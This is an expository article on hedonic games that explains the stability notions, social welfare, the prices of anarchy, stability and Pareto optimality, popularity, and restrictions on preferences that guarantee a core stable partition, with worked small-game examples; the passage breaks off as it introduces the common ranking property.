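# Stability and social welfare in hedonic games

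## What is a hedonic game, and how are stability and welfare measured?

A hedonic game is a mathematical model of how people, firms or other decision-makers sort themselves into groups. Each participant, or agent, belongs to exactly one group and cares only about who else is in it. Applications listed in *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) include research teams, coalition governments, clusters in social networks and the allocation of tasks among wireless devices.

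Researchers who study these games ask whether a division into groups will last when agents are free to move, and how much it benefits the agents in total. A division can do well on one measure and badly on the other, even in a game with two agents.

### The model

Let N be a finite set of n agents. A coalition is any non-empty subset of N. A coalition of one agent is a singleton, and N is the grand coalition. Each agent i ranks the coalitions that contain it. The ranking is complete and transitive, so i can compare any two such coalitions and its strict preferences never form a cycle, though ties may occur. An outcome is a partition π of N, which places each agent i in exactly one coalition, π(i). Agent i prefers partition π to partition π′ exactly when it prefers π(i) to π′(i).

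Three agents can be partitioned in five ways: all together, all apart, or as a pair and a single agent, which can be done in three ways. As Aziz and Savani point out, agent 1 is indifferent between the partition with everyone apart and the one that pairs 2 with 3, because agent 1 is alone in both. "Hedonic" here means only that agents care about who is in their own coalition, not how the others are grouped. The model therefore doesn't fit a firm whose profits fall when two rivals merge, since that firm is affected by a coalition it doesn't belong to.

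Earlier cooperative game theory, starting with von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, mostly assigned a value to each coalition and studied how its members might share it. Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, instead gave each agent a utility that depends on both the goods it consumes and the coalition it belongs to. Agents could still exchange goods in this model, and Greenberg and Dreze found that Pareto optimality may require transfers between coalitions. (An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes someone better off and no one worse off.) They also introduced two notions of individual stability. The model without consumption goods drew wide attention only about twenty years later. Bullinger (2022), in *Computing Desirable Outcomes in Coalition Formation*, traces the revival to Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001), Cechlárová and Romero-Medina (2001), and Bogomolnaia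 and Jackson (2002). The field takes its definitions of Nash stability and additively separable games from Bogomolnaia and Jackson's paper, *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*.

### From values to utilities

Each agent belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, which is more than half a million when n is 20. Ranking them all is impractical, so most research on welfare starts from the value vᵢ(j) that agent i assigns to each other agent j. Three formulas convert these values into the utility uᵢ(C) that agent i gets from a coalition C. In each formula, the sum is over all members j of C other than i.

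- Additively separable: uᵢ(C) = Σ vᵢ(j)
- Fractional: uᵢ(C) = Σ vᵢ(j) / |C|
- Modified fractional: uᵢ(C) = Σ vᵢ(j) / (|C| − 1)

A lone agent has utility 0 under all three formulas. The modified fractional formula averages an agent's values for its companions. The fractional formula also includes the agent itself in the average, with value zero. In *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games*, Demeulemeester and Peters (2024) treat the three classes together by writing utility as the plain sum times a factor that depends only on the coalition's size m. The factor is 1 for the plain sum itself, 1/m for the fractional formula and 1/(m − 1) for the modified fractional formula.

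Suppose three agents a, b and c have symmetric values, meaning that any two agents assign each other the same value. That value is 3 for a and b, 2 for a and c, and 2 for b and c. The agents' utilities in the coalitions {a, b, c} and {a, b} are as follows.

| Formula | a | b | c | Total | a's utility in {a, b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additively separable | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| Fractional | 5/3 | 5/3 | 4/3 | 14/3 | 3/2 |
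| Modified fractional | 5/2 | 5/2 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

Agent a gains from c's arrival under the first two formulas and loses under the third. Under additive utilities, any newcomer with a positive value is welcome. Under either average, an agent who already has company welcomes a newcomer only if the newcomer's value exceeds the agent's current utility. Because the two averages have denominators that differ by one, a's utility in the pair {a, b} is 3/2 under the fractional formula and 3 under the modified one, so a welcomes c, whose value is 2, under the fractional formula but not the modified one.

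### Moves by a single agent

A hedonic game can be treated as an ordinary non-cooperative game. In *Nash Stable Outcomes in Fractional Hedonic Games*, Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2018) do this by giving the n agents n candidate coalitions, which can be pictured as numbered rooms. An agent's strategy is the number of the room it enters, and some rooms may stay empty. A partition is Nash stable if no agent gains by moving alone to another existing coalition or to an empty room, where it would form a singleton. Such a partition is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies (strategies without randomization).

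A hedonic game with only two agents can lack a Nash stable partition. Suppose agent 1 values agent 2 at 1, and agent 2 values agent 1 at −2. The agents are either apart or together. If they are apart, both have utility 0, and agent 1 gains by joining agent 2. If they are together, agent 2 has utility −2 and gains by leaving. So neither partition is Nash stable. The game has the structure of matching pennies, in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. *Individual-based stability in hedonic games depending on the best or worst players* (2011) calls this game, with the two agents' roles swapped, the "stalker game".

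Nash stability lets agents come and go without asking anyone. In many settings they cannot, and the other standard notions differ in whose consent a mover needs. Suppose agent i considers leaving π(i) to join a coalition X of the partition, or to be alone, in which case X is empty. The move is gainful if i strictly prefers X with itself added to π(i). The members of X accept the move if none of them is worse off with i than without. The members of π(i) accept it if none of them is worse off after i has gone. Indifference counts as consent, and a single objector is enough for a veto. A partition is

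- individually stable if no agent has a gainful move that every member of the coalition it joins would accept;
- contractually Nash stable if no agent has a gainful move that every member of the coalition it leaves would accept;
- contractually individually stable if no agent has a gainful move that both coalitions would accept.

Each rule has a natural setting. Bullinger recalls that Drèze and Greenberg motivated consent with Meade's example of labour partnerships, where a partner may need all the others' approval to join or leave a firm. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games*, suggest a criminal society, whose gangs are easier to enter than to leave, as a setting for a veto only on leaving. Unanimity seems too strict for a choir or a large club, and Bullinger also studies versions that decide by majority vote. The four notions above remain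 the usual ones, and Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, study them when every coalition must respect fixed size bounds.

In the two-agent game the four rules give four different answers. Welfare here means the sum of the two utilities.

| Notion | Whose consent a mover needs | Apart (welfare 0) | Together (welfare −1) |
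|---|---|---|---|
| Nash stable | nobody's | no | no |
| Individually stable | the coalition it joins | yes | no |
| Contractually Nash stable | the coalition it leaves | no | yes |
| Contractually individually stable | both coalitions | yes | yes |

The agents and their preferences are the same in every row, but who can veto a move differs, and this changes the welfare of the stable partition. If agent 2 can refuse entry, the agents stay apart. If agent 1 can refuse to let agent 2 leave, they stay together, and agent 2 loses more than agent 1 gains.

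The example also shows that a contractually Nash stable partition can keep an agent in a coalition that is worse for them than being alone. A partition is individually rational if no agent would rather be alone, so the partition that puts the agents together is not individually rational, because agent 2 would rather be alone. Individually stable partitions are always individually rational, because an agent who leaves to be alone joins nobody who could object.

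### Moves by groups

Agents who can talk to each other may move together. A blocking coalition is a set of agents who would all be strictly better off if they left their present coalitions and formed their own. A partition is core stable, or in the core, if it has no blocking coalition. It is in the strict core if no set of agents could form a coalition that makes at least one member strictly better off and none worse off. In the two-agent game, the partition that keeps the agents apart is in both the core and the strict core, because agent 2 would rather be alone than with agent 1. The partition that puts them together is in neither, because agent 2 is a blocking coalition by itself.

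Unlike Nash stability, the core lets any number of agents move at once, but they can only form a new coalition, not join an existing one. Monaco, Moscardelli and Velaj (2018), in *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games*, consider the core more realistic where newcomers need permission to enter a group. Bilò and colleagues argue that Nash stability suits settings where agents cannot be assumed to be able to coordinate. Strong Nash stability allows for both group moves and moves into existing coalitions. It requires that no set of agents can all gain by changing coalitions simultaneously, possibly to different ones. It is therefore hard to satisfy, and *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2012) defines an even stricter version.

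Whether a partition is in the core can depend on the utility formula alone. In the three-agent example above, suppose a and b form a pair and c is alone. Under additive or fractional utilities, the grand coalition blocks this partition because all three agents would gain. Under modified fractional utilities, joining the grand coalition would reduce the utilities of a and b from 3 to 5/2 each, and the partition is in the core. Demeulemeester and Peters work through a four-agent game with the same pattern.

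### Which notions imply which

Every veto removes possible moves, so it makes stability easier to attain. Nash stability therefore implies both individual stability and contractual Nash stability, and each of those implies contractual individual stability. Individual stability and contractual Nash stability do not imply each other, as the two single-veto rows in the table show.

Among the stability concepts for group moves, the strict core is contained in the core, and it also implies individual stability. If an agent could gain by joining a coalition that would accept it, the enlarged coalition would leave the agent strictly better off and no other member worse off, which the strict core rules out. The core does not imply individual stability. Suppose agent 1 prefers being with agent 2 to being alone, while agent 2 is indifferent. Staying apart is in the core because agent 2 would not strictly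 gain from joining agent 1, but it is not individually stable because agent 1 would gain from joining agent 2, who would not object.

Neither core stability nor Nash stability implies the other. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) shows this with a game in which agents care only about the size of their coalition. Suppose five agents like being in a pair best and being alone least. Any two members of a coalition of three or more would gain by leaving as a pair, so a core stable partition contains only pairs and singletons. With five agents, someone must then be alone and would gain by joining a pair, so no core stable partition is Nash stable. The grand coalition is Nash stable, since an agent who leaves it would be alone, but it is not core stable, since any two agents would gain by leaving together.

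A three-agent game from Sung and Dimitrov distinguishes most of the stability notions. Agent 1's preferences, from best to worst, are a pair with agent 2, being alone, the grand coalition, and a pair with agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 both like the grand coalition best and being alone least, and each is indifferent between its two possible partners. If agent 1 is alone and the others form a pair, the partition is Nash stable. If agents 1 and 2 form a pair, agent 3 wants to join them but agent 1 refuses, so the partition is individually stable but not contractually Nash stable. In the grand coalition, agent 1 wants to leave but the other two refuse to let it, so the partition is contractually Nash stable but not individually stable. The first two partitions are in the core, but the strict core is empty.

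Of the four single-agent notions, only contractual individual stability can always be satisfied. Pagano and Schlenga (2026), in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, note that for each of the other three, some additively separable game has no stable partition. When an agent gains by moving and both the coalition it leaves and the one it joins accept the move, nobody is worse off, because agents in other coalitions are unaffected. Each of the n agents has only 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions to rank, so it can improve at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 times if it never becomes worse off. A sequence of such moves must therefore stop, and it can stop only at a contractually individually stable partition. Sung and Dimitrov use this argument to prove a stronger result, in which whole groups may move as long as no agent loses. Contractual individual stability is a weak requirement, however, since every partition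 in the two-agent game satisfies it.

### Social welfare

The social welfare of a partition π, which economists call utilitarian welfare, is the sum of all agents' utilities, SW(π) = Σ uᵢ(π(i)). A hedonic game in its original form contains only agents' rankings of coalitions, and every stability notion above depends only on those rankings. But adding utilities is meaningful only if they are cardinal, so that the size of the difference between two utilities matters, and if one unit of utility counts the same for every agent.

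The two-agent game shows that welfare depends on the scale of each agent's utilities. Suppose we multiply agent 1's utilities by 3, so that it values agent 2 at 3 instead of 1. Agent 1 still prefers being together and agent 2 still prefers being alone, so the stability entries in the table don't change. But the welfare of being together rises from −1 to 1. The veto on entry still keeps the agents apart, which is now the worse partition. Pagano and Schlenga describe the problem as agents competing by "naming the bigger number". They also observe that being alone gives a natural baseline of 0. This fixes the zero point of each agent's scale, but not its unit.

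A statement about welfare in a hedonic game is only as well justified as the assumption that agents' values share a common unit. That assumption may be easy to justify when the values represent money or output, but when they represent how much agents like each other, the modeller has to assume a common unit. Symmetric games build in part of this assumption, because any two agents assign the same number to each other's company.

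Utilitarian welfare also depends only on the total value that each pair of agents gets from being together, not on how the two share it. Pagano and Schlenga note that replacing vᵢ(j) and vⱼ(i) by their average leaves the utilitarian welfare of every partition unchanged. In the original two-agent game, this makes each agent value the other at −1/2. Being together still has welfare −1, but both agents now want to be apart and staying apart is Nash stable, so stability does depend on how the total is split.

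### How much welfare stability costs

The price of anarchy and the price of stability measure how much welfare is lost by requiring a partition to be stable. Both compare stable partitions with an optimum π*, a partition with the highest possible welfare. For a given game and stability notion, the price of anarchy is SW(π*) / SW(π) for the worst stable partition π, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best stable partition. For a class of games, each price is the highest value it takes or approaches over the games in the class. A price of 1 means no welfare is lost, and a price of 2 means half of the attainable welfare can be lost.

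The price of anarchy bounds the welfare loss when agents reach a stable partition and nobody controls which one. Bilò and colleagues defend the price of stability for cases where a designer proposes a partition and each agent can only accept it or defect. The best stable partition is then the best one the designer can propose without any agent defecting.

In the three-agent example, with modified fractional utilities, the grand coalition has the highest welfare, 7. It is also the only Nash stable partition, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1 for Nash stability. The only core stable partition pairs a with b and leaves c alone. Its welfare is 6, so both prices are 7/6 for the core. Both partitions are individually stable, the second because a and b would refuse to let c join them. For individual stability, the price of anarchy is therefore 7/6 and the price of stability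 is 1.

Making a stability notion more demanding can only remove stable partitions from a game. If at least one remains, the welfare of the worst stable partition stays the same or rises, and that of the best stays the same or falls. The price of anarchy therefore cannot rise, and the price of stability cannot fall.

Both prices can be undefined or misleading. Without a stable partition, there is no stable welfare to divide by, so Bilò and colleagues define the prices only for games that have one. The two-agent game therefore has no price of anarchy for Nash stability. For individual stability, the ratio is 0/0. For contractual Nash stability, it is 0/(−1) = 0, which would suggest that stability does better than the optimum. If agent 1's value is 3, the ratio for individual stability becomes 1/0. This could be called an infinite price, but it would also be infinite if the agents gained only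 a thousandth of a unit from being together.

For this reason, many results on prices assume that no agent assigns another a negative value. The grand coalition is then Nash stable under any of the three formulas, since an agent who leaves it ends up alone with utility 0. With fractional utilities, symmetric values do not guarantee that a Nash stable partition exists. Bilò and colleagues give a four-agent counterexample in which one of the values is strongly negative.

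Games with no Nash stable partition are not rare when utilities can be negative. *Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (2024) considers utilities drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. For a partition into k coalitions to be Nash stable, each of the n agents must be in the coalition it likes best, which happens with probability at most (1/k)ⁿ. The paper shows that the sum of these probabilities over all partitions tends to 0 as n grows. A price of anarchy based on Nash stability would therefore exclude almost all large games of this kind.

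## Are stable partitions Pareto optimal, and does Pareto optimality secure high welfare?

Every hedonic game has a Pareto optimal partition, even if it has no Nash stable one. A partition is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Since each agent can improve only finitely often, a sequence of Pareto improvements must end, and it can end only at a Pareto optimal partition. Pareto optimality is a natural minimum standard of efficiency because it doesn't require a common unit of utility, but a Pareto optimal partition can still have very low or even negative social welfare.

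### Which stable partitions are Pareto optimal

Every partition π in the strict core is Pareto optimal. Suppose π′ were a Pareto improvement on π, and let i be an agent who is strictly better off in π′. The other members of i's coalition π′(i) are at least as well off as in π, so these agents could form π′(i), which the strict core rules out.

The core guarantees less, because it rules out improvements that benefit everyone but not always those that leave some agents indifferent. If agent 1 wants to be with agent 2 and agent 2 is indifferent, staying apart is in the core but is not Pareto optimal. If no agent is ever indifferent between two coalitions, every partition in the core is Pareto optimal. To see why, suppose π′ Pareto dominates π and agent i is better off in π′. Every member of π′(i) is then in a new coalition and is no worse off, so without indifference they all gain and π′(i)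 blocks π.

Even when preferences include ties, a game with a non-empty core has a core stable partition that is Pareto optimal. We can find one by starting from any core stable partition and making Pareto improvements until none is left. The final partition is still core stable, because no player is worse off in it than in the original, so any coalition that blocked it would have blocked the original too.

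Nash stable partitions need not be Pareto optimal. Suppose four agents care only about the size of their coalition. From best to worst, agent 1 ranks the sizes 3, 2, 4, 1, and the other three agents rank them 2, 4, 3, 1. The grand coalition is Nash stable because an agent who leaves it ends up alone. No other partition is Nash stable, because an agent who is alone gains by joining others, and if the agents form two pairs, agent 1 gains by joining the other pair. Yet all four agents prefer two pairs to the grand coalition.

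The two pairs are individually stable because the pair that agent 1 wants to join would refuse agent 1. In this game, a veto on entry makes everyone better off. But the grand coalition is Nash stable and therefore also satisfies the other three single-agent stability notions, so none of the four implies Pareto optimality.

Conversely, every Pareto optimal partition is contractually individually stable, because a move that benefits the player and harms no one in the coalition they leave or join is a Pareto improvement. *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games* (Aziz, Brandt and Seedig, 2010) defines the contractual strict core as the partitions in which no group can form a coalition that benefits a member and harms nobody, in the group or outside it. Every Pareto optimal partition is in this core for the same reason, but Pareto optimality is stronger because a Pareto improvement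 may require several new coalitions at once.

A partition can be Nash stable and in the contractual strict core without being Pareto optimal. In one example, four agents have symmetric additive values of 1 for the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, 2 for {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and −10 for the other two pairs. The partition into {1, 2} and {3, 4} is stable in both senses and gives each agent utility 1. Agents 1 and 3 would gain by pairing up, but this would leave 2 and 4 alone and worse off. If 2 and 4 also paired up, everyone's utility would rise to 2, so the stable partition has only half the attainable welfare.

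Some restrictions on preferences make stability and Pareto optimality compatible. Caskurlu and Eser's *(Submodular) Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* proves that if every coalition gives all its members the same utility, there is always a partition that is both Pareto optimal and contractually Nash stable.

### Individual rationality and envy

A Pareto improvement raises the sum of utilities, so every partition with the highest welfare is Pareto optimal. Such a partition may still leave an agent worse off than alone. In the two-agent game with agent 1's value raised to 3, being together maximises welfare although agent 2 would rather leave. Symmetric values prevent this, because the values an agent assigns to its companions then have the same sum as the values they assign to it. If that sum were negative, the agent's departure would raise welfare, so the partition could not have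 had the highest welfare.

Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002) pointed out that stability can also be incompatible with other normative properties, such as envy-freeness, which requires that no agent would rather take another agent's place in that agent's coalition. The two conflict in a symmetric additive game with three agents, where a and b each have value 1 with c but value −3 with each other.

| Partition | Utilities of a, b, c | Welfare | Pareto optimal | Individually stable | Envy-free |
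|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c}, {b} | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| {b, c}, {a} | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| {a, b, c} | −2, −2, 2 | −2 | yes | no | yes |
| All apart | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| {a, b}, {c} | −3, −3, 0 | −6 | no | no | no |

In each of the two individually stable partitions, which are also Nash stable, either a or b is alone and envies the other. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010), in *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a symmetric game has a partition that is both Nash stable and envy-free, even though each property can always be satisfied separately.

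The grand coalition in the table is Pareto optimal only because any change would harm c. Serial dictatorship, which Aziz and colleagues use to find Pareto optimal partitions quickly when no value is zero, can produce it. Agents take turns, and each forms a coalition with all the remaining agents it likes. Welfare is 2 if a goes first and takes c, but −2 if c goes first and takes both a and b.

If all agents start alone and make Pareto improvements until none remain, the resulting partition is both Pareto optimal and individually rational. However, finding such a partition can be much harder than finding one that is merely Pareto optimal. Bullinger (2020) proves in *Pareto-Optimality in Cardinal Hedonic Games* that finding a partition with both properties is NP-hard in symmetric additive and symmetric fractional games. Aziz and colleagues show that deciding whether a given partition is Pareto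 optimal is coNP-complete even in symmetric additive games without zero values, so in these games finding a Pareto optimal partition is presumably easier than recognising one.

### The price of Pareto optimality

*Price of Pareto Optimality in Hedonic Games* (Elkind, Fanelli and Flammini, 2016; journal version 2020) introduced the price of Pareto optimality to measure how low the welfare of a Pareto optimal partition can be. It is the highest possible welfare in a game divided by the welfare of the worst Pareto optimal partition, and it is infinite if some Pareto optimal partition has zero or negative welfare. The corresponding ratio for the best Pareto optimal partition is uninformative, since a partition with the highest welfare is always Pareto optimal.

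Elkind and colleagues treat Pareto optimality as a form of stability in which any group may reorganise itself into several coalitions, but anyone who would lose can veto the change. They interpret the price of Pareto optimality as the worst welfare loss for a society that rejects any change that harms one of its members. They prefer this measure to the price of anarchy mainly because a Pareto optimal partition always exists. When a game has no Nash stable partition, agents may cycle among partitions with arbitrarily low welfare, and the price of anarchy does not capture this.

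But the veto that guarantees that a Pareto optimal partition exists also protects agents who benefit at others' expense. In the two-agent game, being together is Pareto optimal only because separating would make agent 1 worse off. The price of Pareto optimality therefore applies to settings where agents need everyone's consent to change anything. If agents can leave without consent, some of the partitions it includes would not last.

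The price depends on the utility formula and on the graph in which an edge joins any two agents with a non-zero value. In the table, D is the graph's maximum degree, the largest number of neighbours any agent has.

| Utilities | Values | Price of Pareto optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Additively separable | non-negative | 1 |
| Additively separable | symmetric, no cycles in the graph | 1 |
| Additively separable | unrestricted | can be infinite |
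| Fractional | symmetric, any positive weights | no upper bound |
| Fractional | symmetric, all 0 or 1 | at most 2D(D + 1) |
| Fractional | symmetric, all 0 or 1, graph is a tree | at most D + 2 |
| Modified fractional | symmetric, any positive weights | no upper bound |
| Modified fractional | symmetric, all 0 or 1 | 1 |

### Additive utilities

With non-negative additive values, merging two coalitions never harms anyone. If one agent assigns a positive value to another, a Pareto optimal partition must put them in the same coalition, because otherwise merging their coalitions would be a Pareto improvement. Every Pareto optimal partition therefore has the maximum social welfare, which is the sum of all the positive values, so the price of Pareto optimality is 1.

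The price is also 1 for symmetric values of either sign if the graph has no cycles. Splitting a coalition into its connected parts changes nobody's utility. If a positive edge then runs between two parts, it is the only edge between them, so merging them benefits its two endpoints and affects nobody else. If a negative edge lies inside a part, splitting the part at that edge also benefits only the edge's endpoints and affects nobody else. A Pareto optimal partition must therefore keep all positive edges inside coalitions and all negative edges between them, which gives the highest possible welfare.

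This result fails even on a triangle. In the game where the pairs {a, c} and {b, c} have value 1 and {a, b} has value −3, the grand coalition has welfare 2(1 + 1 − 3) = −2, while the optimum is 2. The grand coalition is still Pareto optimal, because c has utility 2 there and at most 1 in any other partition, so the price of Pareto optimality is infinite.

Requiring individual rationality would exclude the grand coalition, but it would not bound the welfare loss. Suppose the value between b and c is raised from 1 to a large number M. Player a still gets its highest possible value when paired with c, so this partition is Pareto optimal, and no player in it would rather be alone. Its welfare is 2, while pairing b with c gives 2M.

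### Utilities that average

With fractional utilities, the price of Pareto optimality can be unbounded even if all values are non-negative. Elkind and colleagues use four agents in a line, with value 1 between agents 1 and 2, 2M between 2 and 3, and 1 between 3 and 4. The partition {1, 2}, {3, 4} gives each agent utility 1/2, for a welfare of 2. It is Pareto optimal because agents 1 and 4 would each lose in any other coalition. For M above 1, the best partition pairs 2 with 3 and leaves the others alone, with welfare 2M. The ratio is therefore M, which can be arbitrarily large. Elkind and colleagues instead give the grand coalition as the optimum, but its welfare is only 2(2M + 2)/4 = M + 1. With M = 10, the Pareto optimal partition {1, 2}, {3, 4} has welfare 2, the grand coalition 11 and the best partition 20.

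This example relies on one value being much larger than the others. If all values are 0 or 1 and no agent has more than D neighbours, the price is at most 2D(D + 1). The proof first shows that every agent with positive utility in a Pareto optimal partition has utility at least 1/(D(D + 1)). A coalition with positive welfare must be connected, since splitting off an unconnected part would reduce the denominator in the other members' utilities. If it had more than D(D + 1) members, each would have utility below 1/(D + 1). But any connected coalition can split into stars, each with a central agent and between 1 and D of its neighbours, and everyone in such a star has utility at least 1/(D + 1). All members would gain from the split, so the coalition has at most D(D + 1) members. Each has at least one neighbour in it and hence utility at least 1/(D(D + 1)).

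Let K be the number of agents with positive utility in the Pareto optimal partition. The optimum is at most 2K, which Elkind and colleagues show with a payment scheme:

- Each of the K agents receives 2 units and keeps one of them, which exceeds its utility in the optimum, because no agent's utility reaches 1.
- Of its other unit, it passes some to those neighbours who have utility 0 in the Pareto optimal partition and share its coalition in the optimum. If there are d of them, each gets 1/(d + 1).
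- Agents with utility 0 are never neighbours of one another, since they would gain by pairing up. So if such an agent has k neighbours in its optimal coalition, all k make payments to it. Let d be the largest number of agents that any of the k pays. The coalition has at least d + 1 members, so the agent's utility there is at most k/(d + 1), and it receives at least that much.

The payments total at most 2K and cover everyone's utility in the optimum, so the optimum's welfare is at most 2K. The Pareto optimal partition has welfare at least K/(D(D + 1)), so the ratio of the two is at most 2D(D + 1). This bound may be far from tight. In 2016 Elkind and colleagues knew of no game with 0–1 values whose price of Pareto optimality exceeds D.

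On trees the bound falls to D + 2. The proof uses k, the size of the smallest set of agents that touches every edge. The maximum welfare is at most 2Dk/(D + 1), and every Pareto optimal partition has welfare at least 2k/(D + 3). The ratio is therefore at most D(D + 3)/(D + 1), which is less than D + 2.

Some trees come close to this bound. Suppose a central agent has three neighbours, each with two outer neighbours of its own, so that D = 3 and there are ten agents. In the best partition, the three neighbours each form a star with their outer agents, and the central agent joins one of these stars. Welfare is 3/2 + 4/3 + 4/3 = 25/6. If the central agent forms a star with its three neighbours instead, the six outer agents are alone and welfare is 3/2. This partition is Pareto optimal because any other coalition would give the central agent less than its current utility of 3/4. The ratio is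 25/9, or about 2.8. The same construction gives D − (D − 1)/D² for any D of at least 2. Elkind and colleagues state a lower bound of D − 1/3 and derive it from the grand coalition of this tree. With D = 3, however, the grand coalition has welfare 9/5 and a ratio of only about 2.3, so the bound has to be derived from the central star instead.

These bounds limit the welfare loss when agents have few neighbours. Nash stability gives no such limit, because the grand coalition of a long path is Nash stable and its welfare stays below 2 however many agents there are.

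Under modified fractional utilities with symmetric 0–1 values, a partition is Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest welfare. Elkind and colleagues showed that the price of Pareto optimality in this setting is at most 2, and exactly 1 for bipartite graphs, in which the agents form two sides and edges run only between them. Bullinger then proved that it is 1 for all graphs.

His proof starts from a result of Elkind and colleagues that every coalition in a Pareto optimal partition is a star or a clique, a group in which everyone is a neighbour of everyone else. In a clique of two or more, each member has utility 1. In a star with k outer agents, the central agent has utility 1 and the outer agents have 1/k each, so welfare is 2 whatever k is. Total welfare therefore stays the same if each star is reduced to the central agent and one outer agent, with the other outer agents each placed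 on their own. The resulting partition contains only cliques and single agents, and its welfare is the number of agents in cliques. Bullinger shows that if some other set of cliques covered more agents, the original partition would have a Pareto improvement. This argument fails under the fractional formula, because a star's welfare is 2k/(k + 1) and falls when outer agents leave.

The result also depends on all positive values being equal. Put four agents in a line again, with values 1, M and 1 between adjacent agents, where M > 1. Pairing agent 1 with 2 and agent 3 with 4 gives welfare 4, while pairing only agents 2 and 3 gives 2M. Both partitions are Pareto optimal, so the price grows without bound as M increases. For symmetric games with weights, Bullinger gives an algorithm that repeatedly takes the highest remaining positive value and covers as many agents as possible with cliques of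 that value. It finds a Pareto optimal and individually rational partition with at least half the highest possible welfare.

### Popularity

Pareto optimality lets one agent block a change that everyone else wants. Popularity replaces this veto with a majority vote. A partition is popular if no other partition beats it in a vote in which each agent supports the partition it prefers and indifferent agents abstain. Popular partitions are Pareto optimal, because any Pareto improvement would win such a vote with at least one supporter and no opponents. But a Pareto optimal partition need not be popular. In the triangle with values 1, 1 and −3, the grand coalition is Pareto optimal but loses by two votes to one against the partition that pairs a with c.

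Popularity does not secure high welfare, however, because votes do not reflect how much agents gain or lose. In the fractional game on a line with values 1, 2M and 1, pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 is popular. Any partition that breaks up both pairs makes agents 1 and 4 worse off, so it can at best tie, two votes to two. A partition that breaks up only one pair leaves both members of that pair alone and worse off. Welfare is again lower by a factor of M.

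Popular partitions do not always exist either. In *Settling the Complexity of Popularity in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games*, Bullinger and Gilboa (2025) describe a symmetric additive game with three "top" agents and two "bottom" agents, b₁ and b₂. Each top agent has value 1 with b₁ and 2 with b₂, and all other values are −7. Any partition containing a coalition of three or more agents loses a vote against splitting that coalition into single agents. The only other plausible candidates pair each bottom agent with a top agent and leave the third top agent alone. Suppose t₁ is with b₁, t₂ is with b₂ and t₃ is alone. If t₁ moves to b₂, t₃ joins b₁ and t₂ is left alone, then t₁ and t₃ gain and only t₂ loses. The bottom agents are indifferent, so the new partition wins by two votes to one, and the same kind of change defeats it in turn.

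All six partitions of this kind are Nash stable and core stable and have the highest possible welfare, 6, but each loses a majority vote to another partition. Brandt and Bullinger (2020) study mixed popular partitions, which always exist. A mixed popular partition is a lottery over partitions, and no alternative beats the lottery on average. In the five-agent game, choosing each of the six partitions with equal probability gives a mixed popular partition.

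Deciding whether a game has a popular partition is very hard in general. Bullinger and Gilboa prove that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for additive games and for fractional games, in the latter case even if all values are non-negative. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ are about whether some solution withstands every possible challenge, in this case whether some partition loses to no other partition in a vote. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, because even a correct answer can be hard to check. Additive games with non-negative values are an exception, since the grand coalition is every agent's favourite and is therefore always popular.

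Gilboa (2026), in *Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games*, settles the corresponding question for strongly popular partitions, which win a vote against every other partition. A game has at most one, because two partitions cannot both beat each other. Deciding whether one exists is complete for PCW, a class that contains NP and coNP and lies within Σ₂ᵖ. This also holds for additive games and for fractional games with non-negative values. The test is simple in additive games with non-negative values, where a strongly popular partition exists exactly when the graph of positive values is connected. If it is connected, any partition other than the grand coalition separates an agent from someone it values, and nobody gains in return. If it is not, splitting the grand coalition into its connected parts leaves everyone indifferent, so the vote between the two partitions is a tie.

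## Which restrictions on preferences guarantee a core stable partition, and how efficient is it?

A game with only three agents can have an empty core. Suppose agent 1 likes agent 2 best, agent 2 likes agent 3 best, and agent 3 likes agent 1 best. Everyone prefers being in either possible pair to being alone and ranks the grand coalition last. If the agents are all apart or all together, any two of them gain by forming a pair. If 1 and 2 form a pair, agent 2 would rather be with agent 3, who is alone, so {2, 3} blocks the partition. Similarly, {1, 3} blocks the partition containing {2, 3}, and {1, 2} blocks the one containing {1, 3}.

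Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001) looked for restrictions on preferences that rule out such cycles. They found that neither anonymity (agents care only about the size of their coalition) nor additive separability guarantees a non-empty core, even when combined with other strong conditions.

An anonymous game with six agents shows that a core stable partition may not exist. There is one agent of type A, two of type B and three of type C. The type A agent accepts only coalitions of size 4 or 3 and prefers 4. Type B agents accept only sizes 3 and 5 and prefer 3. Type C agents accept only sizes 5 and 4 and prefer 5. All of them would rather be alone than in a coalition of any other size. Only three coalitions of two or more agents are acceptable to all their members: A with the Bs, A with the Cs, and the Bs with the Cs. Any two of these overlap, so at most one can form. If A is with the Bs,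 A and the Cs gain by forming a coalition of four. The Cs then gain by forming a coalition of five with the Bs, who gain by going back to A.

Additively separable preferences do not guarantee a core stable partition. Suppose five agents are arranged in a ring, and each values the next agent at 2, the previous one at 1 and the other two at −10. Only pairs of neighbours are then acceptable, so at least one agent is left alone. The agent just before it gets at most 1 from its current coalition but would get 2 from joining the lone agent, who would also gain. These two therefore block the partition.

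### A common ranking of coalitions

Cycles like these cannot arise if all agents agree on which coalitions are better. A game has the common ranking property if each coalition S gives all its members the same utility U(S), as when students receive one grade for a group project.

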